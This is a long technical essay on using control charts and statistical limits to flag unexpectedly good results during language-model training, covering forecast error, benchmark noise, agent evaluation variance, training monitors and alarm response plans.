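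Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes how the project records settings, code versions and datasets for every experiment. With such records, a team could sensibly let anyone propose a cause afterwards, but allow only a change logged automatically before the signal to justify resetting the expected curve. Someone other than the person who made the change should approve the reset. For a large gain, the team should also restart from the last checkpoint before the change and train briefly with and without it. If the gain appears in both branches, the change didn't cause it.

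### Trending and short-run processes in factories

Manufacturers have a similar difficulty when a cutting tool wears down and the parts it makes gradually change size. Engineers fit a sloping centre line and place the limits parallel to it, but any error in the slope puts the line further off the more it is extended. If an engineer fits a line to the first 20 points and extends it to point 40, the error in its position there has a standard deviation of about 1.2 times the ordinary scatter. If the limits don't allow for this, the chance of falsely signalling a gain at that point is about 2.5%, nearly 20 times the intended rate. Limits for an extrapolated curve therefore have to widen the further it extends beyond the data.

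Short runs provide too little data to estimate the mean and standard deviation reliably. With normally distributed data and a baseline of five points, a new point crosses the favourable three-sigma limit by chance about 2.6% of the time. With 10 baseline points the rate is 0.9%, and with 20 it is still 0.4%, three times the nominal value.

A common solution is to combine different products on one chart. Muehlenstaedt (2018), in *Control charts in a multi product environment*, studied fabrics at W. L. Gore, which made 147 products in a year, most of them in fewer than ten lots. He subtracted each product's mean from its measurements and divided the result by the product's standard deviation, so all the products shared one scale. A training team could do the same with models of different sizes.

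The false-alarm rate depended heavily on how he estimated the two numbers. In simulations of a stable process, the average run length should have been about 370. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, it was 778. With the median absolute deviation, which is supposed to resist outliers, it was 132, because the estimate was often close to zero for products with very few lots. When he added outliers to 1% of the measurements, the run lengths for all the methods fell to between 76 and 175.

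The ordinary standard deviation gave the longest run length, but it also produced few true alarms. In a simulated fault that shifted 67 lots by eight standard deviations, the average run length was 185, no shorter than for the stable process with outliers. Muehlenstaedt preferred the median with a more robust estimate of the standard deviation, which gave an average run length close to 370 without outliers and 63 for the same fault.

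### When prediction error is too large

The table converts the errors reported above to nats at a loss of 2.3, treating average errors as if they came from a normal distribution. It omits any further measurement scatter.

| Expected curve | Reported error | Standard deviation (nats) | Gain needed to cross three sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats of a small run (*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*) | Standard deviation of 0.0027 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
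| Scaling law for new data mixtures and sizes (*InfoLaw*) | 0.15% on average | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Multi-power law, 400 million parameters (Luo and colleagues) | Root-mean-square error of 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| Scaling law, up to 113 times the compute (*Predict before you train*) | 0.26% on average | 0.007 | 0.022 |

At this loss, the 10% reduction caused by the leak of later tokens would be 0.23, at least ten times the threshold in every row. A leak that lowered the loss by 0.3%, or 0.007, would not cross any of the thresholds.

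Collecting more points from the run doesn't solve this, because an error in the expected curve affects all of them. If the curve is 0.004 too high throughout and the scatter is 0.004, a CUSUM chart signals after about ten points, as it would for a real gain of that size. The chart's speed helps only with changes that begin during a run, after the team has estimated the run's offset from the curve using an early stretch it has checked for errors. For a gain present from the start, the team has only one comparison with the forecast, and the forecast's error limits what the team can detect.

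A chart is therefore worth having if the combined standard deviation of forecast and measurement is at most about a quarter of the smallest gain the team would want to investigate. Three-sigma limits then catch at least 84% of gains of that size at a single point. If the standard deviation is more than a third of that gain, they miss over half. By this standard, current scaling laws are precise enough to catch gross errors in the loss of a run that resembles its pilots, but not subtle leaks, which need direct tests.

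Benchmark forecasts are much less accurate. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports average errors of just under 3 percentage points for runs with up to 6.7 times the compute of the runs used to fit the forecast. With errors of that size, a three-sigma limit is about 11 points above the forecast, which is well over the 6 points that the 31 nearly impossible tasks contributed to GPT-5.2's score on SWE-bench Verified.

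For a large run with a new design, the team may not know how large the forecast's error is. The best it can do is train several pilots of the new design, predict the largest pilot's result from the others, and see how far off the prediction is. If that error is already bigger than the gains that matter, a chart of the run's level will mostly reflect how little the team knows about the new design. Charting sudden changes within the run would still be worthwhile.

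## Random variation in benchmark scores

Even if a team could forecast a model's ability exactly, the model's benchmark scores would scatter around the forecast for three reasons. A different, equally good set of test questions would give a different score. The model may answer the same question differently each time, because it usually picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. And training keeps adjusting the parameters, so neighbouring checkpoints can get different questions right even when neither is better overall.

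### Questions and answers

The share of correct answers on $n$ independent questions varies in the same way as the share of defective parts in a batch. The standard error of a score of $p$ (its standard deviation due to sampling) is therefore again $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points for 200 questions and 1.6 for 1,000, so three-sigma limits are about 10.6 and 4.7 points from the expected score.

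The formula covers the choice of questions and the randomness of the answers together. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates them. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model answers question $i$ correctly, then

$$p(1-p) = \text{variance of } p_i \text{ between questions} + \text{average of } p_i(1-p_i).$$

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and a 10% chance on the rest. Its average score is 50%, so the total variance per question is 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from differences between questions and 0.09 from randomness in the model's answers. With 200 questions, rerunning the same test gives a standard deviation of 2.1 points, rather than the 3.5 points implied by the total variance.

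A chart that uses the same questions at every checkpoint shows only the smaller figure, because a test that happens to be easy is equally easy every time. The larger figure applies if the expected score comes from a different set of questions, or if the team wants to know whether the model has improved on questions outside the test. Wang points out that a training curve doesn't show any of the noise from the choice of questions, so two curves can be clearly separated just because the test happened to favor one of them.

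The difference can be large. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight attempts by a small coding model at each of 128 tasks. The model never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10, so only the other 35 contributed to random variation in the score. For a score based on four attempts per task, the standard deviation between reruns was 1.01 points, while the formula gives 1.75.

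A team can measure how much a model's answers vary by chance by generating several answers to each question at one checkpoint. Wang recommends calculating the variance within each question and averaging across questions, instead of comparing the total scores of reruns. In a simulation with 100 questions and five answers to each, the estimate from comparing totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the recommended method.

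### Two checkpoints on the same questions

When two checkpoints are scored on different tests, the standard error of the difference between their scores is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of one score. At 50% accuracy, the three-sigma limits on the difference are ±15 points with 200 questions per test and ±6.7 points with 1,000.

If they take the same test, the team can compare them question by question. Let $b$ be the number of questions that only the new checkpoint gets right and $c$ the number that only the old one gets right. The gain is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of

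$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose a model's score on 1,000 questions rises from 50% to 54% because 90 answers change from wrong to right and 50 change from right to wrong. The paired standard error is 1.18 points, so the gain is 3.4 standard errors. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of 2.23 points, and the gain would be only 1.8 standard errors.

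Wang compared over 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of a single score. Neighbouring checkpoints are more alike than most pairs of models, so pairing should reduce the error more for them. Averaging several answers to each question reduces it further. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the difference between two models scoring near 50% must be about 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

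Averaging over neighbouring checkpoints has a similar effect without extra answers. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. The paired difference was 1.7 standard errors with single checkpoints and 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive ones. Averaging makes a chart slower to respond, however, since a gain that starts at the latest checkpoint raises a five-checkpoint average by only a fifth of the gain.

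### Clusters of related questions

These standard errors assume that questions are independent. Many benchmarks contain several questions about one passage, or versions of one problem with different names and numbers. If each cluster has $m$ questions and the correlation between results within a cluster is $\rho$, the variance of the score grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on school mathematics problems generated from templates. Results on problems from the same template had a correlation of 0.74. With ten problems per template, this multiplies the variance of the average score by 7.7, so 100 problems carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. Ordinary 95% intervals, which treat the problems as independent, contained the true score only 51% of the time. Tasks from the same code project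 in SWE-bench Verified are much less alike, with a correlation of about 0.03. Even so, drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation of the score from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

When the questions stay fixed, clusters matter because results on related questions tend to change together. Suppose a test has 100 templates with ten problems each, and a checkpoint suddenly solves every problem from four templates that it always failed before. The score rises by 4 points. The paired formula gives a standard error of 0.62 points, which makes the gain 6.5 standard errors. But this formula treats the 40 newly solved problems as independent, when the model has learned only four things. If the team adds up the changes within each template and calculates the standard error from those 100 totals, it gets 1.96 points, and the gain is only 2.0 standard errors. *evalci* (2026),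 which describes a software library for such comparisons, cites *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) as reporting clustered standard errors more than three times as large as the usual ones.

### Movement between checkpoints

The sampling formula doesn't account for variation from training, so a team has to measure the movement between checkpoints directly. *Signal and Noise* also tests whether the scatter among a run's last checkpoints is a good stand-in for other kinds of training noise. The researchers trained 20 models with a billion parameters each, ten differing only in their initial parameters and ten only in the order of the data. Benchmarks with more scatter between the last checkpoints also had more between models with different initial parameters ($R^2 = 0.82$) and between models with different data orders ($R^2 = 0.86$).

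The noise varied widely between benchmarks. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it was 0.3% of the score on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a passage, and 6.3% on HumanEval. At a HumanEval score of 40%, that would be 2.5 points. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, a smaller model's highest and lowest accuracy over its last 30 checkpoints differed by 1.7 points. Control limits calculated from checkpoints at the end of a run may be too narrow for the middle, where the learning rate is higher and the model probably changes more between checkpoints.

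Adding questions to a benchmark doesn't necessarily reduce this noise. Scores varied most between checkpoints on the largest benchmark in the study, which had about 33,000 machine-generated questions, and varied less on 300 questions from an easier science test. One change to the parameters can alter thousands of answers at once, so the changes in answers don't average out as independent errors would.

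In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in the random seed used to set their initial parameters, and tested 21 checkpoints of each on 13 benchmarks. The table compares the spread between seeds, in points, with the sampling standard error, which is the study's 95% margin divided by 1.96.

| Benchmark | Questions | Sampling standard error (points) | Standard deviation between seeds (points) |
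|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.37 | 0.57 |

Madaan and colleagues note that the spread between seeds is generally well below the 95% margin. This comparison is lenient because the margin is about twice the standard error. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the spread between seeds is about 1.5 times the standard error. Three-sigma limits from the sampling formula would lie 1.1 points either side of the mean, and about 2.7% of ordinary runs would cross the upper limit, instead of the expected 0.135%. These models were close to guessing on MMLU, which may explain the extra spread. If D is the correct answer to 27% of questions and A to 23%, a guessing model that switches from always choosing A to always choosing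 D gains 4 points without learning anything.

### Agents, with few tasks and costly runs

An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve agent configurations ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between a configuration's highest and lowest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, with standard deviations of up to 1.8 points. If two agents are compared using one run each, an improvement of 2 or 3 points could easily be luck.

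Scores varied just as much in the half of the configurations that used a temperature of zero, at which the model always picks its most probable token. When two tokens are almost equally probable, rounding differences in the hardware can change which one the model picks, and a single different token can lead the agent to another approach. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

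Repeating the runs helps, but small gains take many runs to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs of each version, and a 1-point gain about 36. Those figures are consistent with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection. With a three-sigma limit instead of the 5% significance level, the 2-point gain would take 17 runs of each version.

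Leaving out tasks is a risky way to save money. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed finished evaluations to see how early a partial run would have supported the same conclusions. On SWE-bench Verified, a partial run needed nearly all the tasks, and on the smaller SWE-bench Lite, even 95% of the tasks weren't enough. A team with a limited budget will probably do better testing fewer checkpoints. It should still repeat the runs at one or two of them because, as *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains, one run per task can't show how often runs of the same task agree.

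A confidence interval for an agent's average score is also too narrow to serve as a control limit. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), which has 26 engineering tasks and ran one agent three times, gives an interval for variation between runs and a wider one that also allows for the choice of tasks. It warns that neither interval predicts the score of a new complete run, which a control limit has to do. With three total scores and an assumed normal distribution, a 95% prediction interval for the fourth extends about five sample standard deviations on either side of the mean.

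### Scores near 0% and 100%

The standard error shrinks as a score approaches 0% or 100%, so a limit that suits a score of 50% is far too wide at 2%. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found the same pattern at the top of the scale, where agent configurations with higher scores varied less between runs.

Recalculating the standard error isn't enough, because the distribution also becomes lopsided. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly. The three-sigma limit is just under 5%, or 10 correct answers. The exact binomial probability of 10 or more is 0.75%, over five times the intended 0.135%. Getting below the intended rate requires a limit of 12 correct answers, or 6%.

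Even a perfect score can lie within the control limits, as it did for the model that normally gets 95% of 150 questions right. In that case, the team needs harder questions or a different measure.

Small benchmarks make these problems worse. If an agent fails all of its 20 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero, yet an agent with a true success rate of 14% would also fail all 20 tasks 5% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns that error bars based on the normal distribution are usually much too small for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. It recommends Bayesian intervals or other methods designed for small samples.

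### Changes to the test setup

A change in how the team runs the test can move the score much more than any of this noise. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one fixed set of model outputs scored from 54.6% to 90.4% under three rules for extracting the final answer. In the same paper, a model scored 75–77% on MMLU with most methods, but 21% when the program compared the probabilities of the answer letters at the wrong place in a chat prompt. A team that fixed this mistake halfway through a run would see the score rise by more than 50 points.

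Even a space at the end of the prompt can affect a benchmark score. *InfiX-V1* (2026) explains that most tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, attach a space to the word after it. If the prompt ends with a space, the model has to continue with a version of the next word that it rarely sees in that position. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that rewording prompts without changing their meaning can lower scores by up to about 21%.

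Agent benchmarks have more parts that can change. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work on a command line, and the same agents' scores moved by up to 12 points. On five tasks, the pass rate rose from at most 15% to over 50%, largely because the old tests had rejected valid solutions. Time limits mattered just as much. More than half of the failed attempts had run out of time, and a longer limit closed most of a 20-point gap between two programs that connected the same model to its tools. Faster servers could therefore raise an agent's score without any change to the model. Changing the sampling temperature can also do this. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested scored 20.4% at a temperature of 0 and 31.4% at a temperature of 1.

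A team can catch most of these effects by keeping one old checkpoint as a reference and retesting it alongside each new one. If the reference's score also jumps, the setup has changed. Terminal-Bench now uses version numbers to show what an update requires. A new first number means everyone has to rerun the agents, a new second number means regrading the saved results is enough, and a new third number means the old scores still hold. The same distinction would work for deciding when to recalculate a chart's expected curve.

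### Accuracy or the probability of the right answer

Accuracy doesn't measure improvements that leave the model's choice unchanged. If the probability of the right answer rises from 20% to 30% while a wrong answer stays at 35%, accuracy stays the same, but the log probability of the right answer rises by 0.41 nats. Every question therefore contributes some information to a continuous measure.

*Signal and Noise* divides the spread of scores between different models by the scatter between checkpoints. For small models, switching from accuracy to the log probability of the correct answer, adjusted for length, raised this ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. Forecasts also improved on most benchmarks, but on SQuAD, a reading test, the forecast error rose from 7.6% to 27.8%.

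Some of the reported advantages are misleading. Madaan and colleagues divide the mean score by its standard deviation across seeds. On MMLU, this ratio is 348 for the probability measure and 52 for accuracy. But the average probability was 0.2511, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing. Subtracting the guessing level first reduces the ratios to about 1.5 and 1.7, so neither measure had detected any ability.

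In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) tested measures by how steadily they rise during training, how far they get from chance and how consistently they rank models. The probability a model assigns to the right answer did better in 93% of its comparisons for models with 2 billion parameters, but in 63% for three larger models, for which accuracy was much more informative than it was for the smaller ones.

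The log probability is the better choice when accuracy is still near chance, and probably also when it is close to 100% and has little room to rise. It is less useful for tasks with many valid solutions, such as writing a program, because a model can get better at them while giving less probability to the one reference solution. It is also a poor measure of a model that reasons at length before it answers, unless the team measures the probability after the reasoning. In those cases it is better to chart the pass rate, averaged over several attempts.

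### Limits from ten past checkpoints

Ten checkpoints are enough for a rough limit. *Signal and Noise* reports that for most benchmarks, the standard deviation of ten checkpoints was within 20% of the standard deviation of 30 only about 45–80% of the time. With 20 checkpoints this rose to around 95%, but those 20 were among the 30, which made the two values more likely to agree. If scores were independent and normally distributed, the standard deviation of 20 checkpoints would be within 20% of the true value about 78% of the time.

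The numbers in this example are invented. At each of ten equally spaced checkpoints, a model answers all 500 questions in a benchmark once. Its scores are 41.0, 43.2, 41.4, 42.6, 44.4, 42.8, 45.0, 44.0, 46.2 and 44.4%.

1. Confirm that all ten checkpoints had the same questions, prompt, grading program and time limit, and rerun any that didn't.
2. Fit a straight line. Here it rises by 0.43 points per checkpoint and predicts 45.8% for the eleventh. For scores below about 20% or above 80%, fit the line to the log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, instead.
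3. Calculate the scatter around the line. Divide the sum of the squared deviations by 8 instead of 10, because the line has two fitted constants, and take the square root. The result is 1.03 points.
4. Compare this with the randomness of the answers. Suppose repeated answers at one checkpoint give a standard deviation of 0.95 points, so that most of the scatter comes from the answers. Four answers per question at every checkpoint would then reduce the scatter to about 0.6 points. If the repeated answers had given 0.3 points, extra answers would hardly help.
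5. Widen the limit to allow for errors in the line and in the standard deviation. Extending this line by one checkpoint multiplies the standard deviation by 1.21, to 1.25 points. With only ten scores, the equivalent of three sigma is 4.28 standard deviations, from Student's t-distribution with 8 degrees of freedom. The upper limit is therefore $45.8 + 4.28 \times 1.25 \approx 51.2\%$. Simply adding three times 1.03 would put it at 48.9%, and about 2% of ordinary scores would cross it.
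6. If many earlier runs of the same recipe give a reliable standard deviation of about the same size, use 3 instead of 4.28. The limit falls to 49.6%.
7. When a score crosses the limit, test that checkpoint and the reference checkpoint again. If only the new checkpoint's gain holds up, list the questions it gained and lost, and group them by source to see whether a few clusters account for the rise.

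## What training teams monitor and how they respond to alarms

A team can retest a suspiciously high score only if someone notices it. Training teams already run many automatic checks, but nearly all are meant to catch failing runs, and most would not flag a surprisingly good result.

### Detectors for spikes and divergence

The most visible failure in a large run is a loss spike, a sudden jump in the training loss. The loss often returns to its old path within a few hundred steps, but sometimes it never recovers. *ZClip* (Kumar, Owen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 540-billion-parameter run with more than 20 spikes. After each one, the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and skipped several hundred batches of data. Dealing with spikes added 30 days to a 65-billion-parameter run. Disruptions like these help explain why teams built detectors for increases in loss first.

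Forgather's *Divergence Detection and Checkpoint Preservation* describes a detector that smooths the loss and records the lowest smoothed value so far. It stops the run when the smoothed loss is at least 1.0 above that minimum three times in a row. An earlier version compared a fast moving average of the loss with a slow one, but it missed real spikes because the slow average lagged behind the falling loss and stayed above it.

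If the loss suddenly falls, the program only records a new minimum, which can lead to a misleading alarm later. Suppose the loss is normally 2.3, but a stretch of duplicated text lowers the smoothed value to 1.2. When fresh text returns, the loss goes back to 2.3, which is 1.1 above the minimum. With the default settings, the program stops the run after nine more readings. Because the alarm comes when the loss returns to normal, the team may look for a fault in good data.

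Forgather also suggests using the detector to catch drops in accuracy. If the code matches the documentation, this setting would catch improvements instead, because the detector reacts to rises above the lowest value so far. With the suggested threshold of 1.3, a run would stop if its accuracy improved from 25% to 33% and stayed there.

Experiment-tracking services such as Weights & Biases let teams program their own alerts, so they could easily set one for an unusually low loss. RL tools seem to focus on failure, as the spike detectors do. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes diagnostics that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and training software, has added to its RL library.

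Engineers also read loss curves by eye. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024) presents a gallery of curves and sorts the spikes by how well the loss recovers. One curve shows a sudden gain. While testing the speed of a 7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, Bekman saw the loss fall from 4 to 2.5 within 480 training samples, after a long period of much slower improvement. A colleague called it "the grokking moment". The model was still improving on its training text, so this wasn't grokking in the usual sense. The model may have suddenly learned something general, but Bekman and Foreman don't describe any check for repeated text or a bug. That was reasonable for a short speed test, but the same curve would deserve an investigation in a run that cost millions of dollars.

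### ZClip

ZClip resembles a control chart more closely because it monitors the gradient norm at every step. The gradient measures how much the loss would change with a small change in each parameter, and its norm is its overall size. An unusually large gradient can cause a damaging parameter update and often comes just before a loss spike.

ZClip keeps running estimates of the norm's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, with a weight of 3% on the newest value. It then computes

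$$z = \frac{\text{gradient norm} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

and intervenes when $z$ is above 2.5. Instead of alerting anyone, it shrinks the gradient until its norm is $\mu + (2.5^2/z)\,\sigma$. Suppose the mean is 0.20 and the standard deviation 0.02. A norm of 0.30 has a $z$ of 5, so ZClip reduces the norm to 0.225. More extreme gradients end up even closer to the mean.

ZClip updates its running estimates with the reduced norm, so a spike has little effect on later limits. But if the norm rises permanently, the estimates gradually follow it, as any running-average baseline does. This suits ZClip's purpose because a gradient norm has no fixed correct value over a long run.

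Kumar and colleagues tested ZClip on models with a billion parameters. At one fairly high learning rate, training had 12 loss spikes without clipping, 6 with a fixed limit on the gradient norm, and none with ZClip. The final test losses were 2.90, 2.33 and 2.18, respectively. At lower learning rates, where training was already stable, ZClip's benefit was small.

ZClip assumes that gradient norms are roughly normally distributed over short periods. A statistical test rejected this assumption early in training and only just failed to reject it later ($p = 0.0508$). But ZClip can tolerate many false alarms because each one does little harm and nobody has to investigate it. If the norms were independent and normally distributed, ZClip would shrink about 74 ordinary gradients in a run of 12,000 steps.

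ZClip never reacts to an unusually small gradient. When a model trains on text it has memorised, its predictions are already nearly right and the gradients tend to be small, so an alert for small gradients could help find duplicated data. A person would need to investigate the alert, because enlarging the gradient would only make the model memorise the text more thoroughly.

### Rules that correct training should obey

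Many faults produce no spike. Wan et al. (2025) list several that occur in large runs without a clear error message, including jobs that hang, hardware that corrupts data, and training that departs from its usual path.

*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in the training of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters that took three and a half months to train on 384 GPUs. Several GPUs held copies of the same small layers, which were supposed to stay identical. Because of the bug, the program clipped the gradients on only one GPU, and the copies drifted apart. The loss looked normal, so nobody noticed for 10 days.

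The loss was in fact too good, because the team has to merge the copies into one to use the model, and the merged model has a higher loss. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model, merging raised the test loss by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000. A control chart would probably have missed the bug, because the loss recorded during training stayed on its expected path.

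The researchers' program, TrainCheck, checks rules that correct training should obey, such as "these copies must be identical". It infers the rules, and when each one applies, from example programs that work properly. In the small reproduction, the bug first took effect in the second training step and TrainCheck caught it in the third. It caught 18 of the 20 real errors that the researchers reproduced, each within one step of the fault. On correct programs, its false-positive rate was below 2% when it had five or six examples to learn from.

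Detectors that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradient norm caught only 2 of the 20 errors, both cases where the model had stopped learning altogether. Standard anomaly detectors raised alarms throughout training however the researchers tuned them, and they also raised alarms on the corrected programs. They had no expected curve to compare against, so they flagged planned improvement, such as a fast-falling loss, as an anomaly. The comparison is good evidence against charting raw loss, but weaker evidence against charting residuals from an expected curve.

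TrainCheck treats a broken rule as a fault whether it makes the results better or worse. For example, a rule that parameters must not change during evaluation would catch a program that accidentally trains on held-out data. The earlier last-token test for leaks is also a rule of this kind. But TrainCheck can't detect contamination or reward hacking if the training code is working as written.

None of the 20 error descriptions mentions a result that looked too good. The descriptions came mostly from bug reports and forums, where people mostly report training that crashes, stalls or disappoints them. Errors that make results look better than they are may be just as common but go unreported.

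### What published training logs show

Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 11 trillion tokens. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* reports that the logs showed no sign of a problem for the first two days. At around a trillion tokens, the loss curve looked fine, but the model scored lower on benchmarks than the company's previous model had at the same stage, even though that model had only 1.7 billion parameters.

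The team had tested nearly every other difference between the two runs, so it suspected the code that split the new model across GPUs. It trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without the split, and the split version was consistently worse. Both GPUs had started from the same random seed, so their initial parameters were correlated. The team fixed the bug within a day and restarted from scratch, discarding about 9% of the planned training.

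The old model's checkpoints served as an expected curve. The same comparison could have flagged a model that was too far ahead, but only with an estimate of how far ahead a 3-billion-parameter model should be. Seeing that a model is doing worse than a smaller one requires no such estimate, which may be one reason bad surprises are easier to notice.

SmolLM3's team did have one check that covered deviations in either direction. It expected training to process 13,500 to 14,000 tokens per second and treated any sustained departure from that range as a warning. Training that is too fast can also be a symptom of a bug. In one error that Jiang and colleagues reproduced, a program passed on only the first item in each batch, which would presumably make every step faster.

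Marin's log of its 8-billion-parameter run gives some idea of which surprises a team pursues. The team did not explain the fall in held-out loss described earlier, or a sharp rise in the same loss after another change of data. It worked much harder on a slow rise in training loss at very low learning rates, resetting the optimiser, removing weight decay and finally rerunning the training while tracking the size of many parameters. The parameters of the model's output layer were growing out of control, and a small penalty on the model's raw outputs fixed the problem.

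The team seems to have concentrated on whatever threatened the run, rather than on bad surprises in general. Later, Marin described its 32-billion-parameter model as "running way ahead" of the smaller one, and noted that the data and batch size were different. A larger model should be ahead, so the lead was no obvious reason for alarm, but without a forecast the team could not tell whether it was too large.

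### Control charts on deployed models

Machine learning researchers already use control charts, mainly for models that have finished training. These models are much easier to monitor because their parameters no longer change. If the incoming data also stay the same, a flat centre line is appropriate.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) applied control charts to the inputs of medical-imaging models. Most of the researchers worked at the US Food and Drug Administration. A model that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays will still give an answer for a knee X-ray, so a hospital needs to know when the wrong images are arriving. Simple statistics such as average brightness couldn't separate the image types, so the researchers trained a network to convert each image into a list of features and measured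 how closely these resembled the average features of suitable images. They also used the suitable images to calculate the mean and standard deviation for the control limits.

This method classified 99.5% of images correctly in separating chest X-rays from other images. In a simulation with 100 images a day, the charts detected a rise in the share of unsuitable images from 0–1% to 3–5% within two days. Three-sigma limits worked well for identifying single images, while CUSUM quickly detected small, lasting changes.

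Such a change is easy to detect with the earlier defect chart. If 0.5% of images are normally unsuitable, the three-sigma limit for a day's 100 images is about 2.6%, so three or more unsuitable images trigger a signal. If the rate rose to 4%, the chart would signal on about three days out of four. At the normal rate, it would give a false alarm about once every 70 days.

*Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks* (Malinovskaya, Mozharovskyi and Otto, 2022) describes a control chart for a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that one of its inner layers produces for each input. The chart compares each new embedding with those of training examples from the class that the model predicted. It uses a measure called data depth, which is high for an embedding in the middle of those examples and low for one at the edge. The chart doesn't require normally distributed data or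 the correct answers, which are rarely available once a model is in use. It can detect a shift in the embeddings' position or an increase in their spread, but it isn't designed to detect a decrease in spread, which could mean that the inputs had become suspiciously alike.

Neither study charts unexpectedly good results during training, and none of the training detectors above is designed to. CUDA-L1's check for sudden leaps in reward comes closest, but its thresholds are fixed multiples of earlier speeds rather than limits based on ordinary variation.

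### Deming's warning about over-adjustment

A team that starts charting good surprises also has to avoid reacting to noise. The statistician W. Edwards Deming warned that adjusting a stable process after every deviation makes it worse. He demonstrated this by dropping marbles through a funnel onto a target. Suppose each marble lands at a random distance $x$ from the point below the funnel, with standard deviation $\sigma$. If nobody moves the funnel, the landing points have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If someone moves it after every drop to cancel the last miss, the next marble lands at

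$$x_{\text{new}} - x_{\text{old}},$$

which has a variance of $2\sigma^2$. The well-meant corrections increase the standard deviation by 41%.

Marin's 32-billion-parameter run had many loss spikes, and the team tried several adjustments before changing the model's design. It lowered the limit on the gradient norm from 1.0 to 0.2, limited the size of parameter updates, skipped the largest updates, rebuilt the optimiser's records and tried a different optimiser. These measures softened or delayed the spikes, which disappeared only after the team changed the design to normalise part of the attention calculation. In Deming's terms, the spikes had a common cause, so the team had to change the system. The adjustments may still have been useful, since the worst instability came after the team accidentally switched one of them off for a few thousand steps.

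With good results, over-adjustment usually means keeping something because it scored well by chance. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best of the ten will score about 1.5 points above their shared true level. If a team credits its latest data change for those 1.5 points and adds more of the same data, it is adjusting the process in response to noise, as in Deming's funnel experiment.

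Selective retesting has a similar effect. If a team reruns every evaluation that scores below expectations until it scores above them, its recorded scores will be about 0.8 standard deviations too high on average. Retesting only the surprisingly good scores would bias the record downward. The team should therefore keep all the results and decide in advance which scores to retest.

### A graded response to an alarm

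Factories often attach an out-of-control action plan to a control chart. The plan is a flowchart that lists which causes the operator should check and in what order, what to do about each one, and whom to call if none of them explains the signal. Engineers revise it as they learn which causes are common.

The order of the checks affects how long an investigation takes. Suppose measuring a checkpoint again takes half an hour and explains 40% of alarms, while writing and running a fresh test takes 16 hours and explains another 30%. If the team stops once it has an explanation, the two checks take an average of 10.1 hours when the repeat measurement comes first and 16.4 hours when the fresh test does.

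For an unexpected gain in training, a plan could look like this:

1. Save the checkpoint, the logs, the random seeds and the position in the training data. Also protect the last checkpoint from before the gain. Training software often deletes old checkpoints, and Forgather's option to keep the best ones selects those with the lowest loss, which are exactly the suspect ones. If the program keeps the three latest checkpoints and the best two, it will delete the last clean one after three more saves.
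2. Measure the checkpoint again, retest an old reference checkpoint, and look for planned changes in the automatic log. This takes little time and should catch most logging errors and changes to the test setup.
3. Measure the loss on held-out text that is confirmed to be absent from the training data.
4. Run fresh tests with newly written questions and a different scoring program. The earlier table of causes gives the results to expect from steps 3 to 5 for each kind of false gain.
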